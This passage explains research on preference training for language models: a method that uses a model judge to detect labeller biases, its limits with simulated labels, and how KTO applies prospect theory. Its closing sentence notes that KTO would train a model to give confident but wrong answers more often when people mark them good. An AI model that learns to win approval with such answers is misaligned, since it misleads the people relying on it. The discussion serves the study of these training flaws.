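The method also depends on the language model that judges the labels. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with training at a fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one. They also chose k and t to separate correct preferences from biased ones.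 Developers would first have to know their own labellers' biases, and would then need similar examples of each.

The labels are the main reason for caution. The researchers decided which answer was biased and how often the simulated labellers chose that answer, and the questions had clear correct answers. When people compare two pieces of advice or two poems, a judge may have no reliable way to tell a bias from a difference in taste.

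In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues applied prospect theory more directly to preference training. Their method, KTO, trains a language model on answers that people have marked as good or bad, without a separate reward model. It measures each answer against a reference point and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve, with adjustable weights for good and bad answers, but it leaves out prospect theory's probability weights. In the original tests, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs of answers. That comparison doesn't show how much prospect theory contributed, because KTO also uses a different kind of label.

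KTO uses prospect theory to describe how people value an answer, but not to detect when they have misjudged it. If most people mark a confident but wrong answer as good, KTO trains the language model to give that answer more often.
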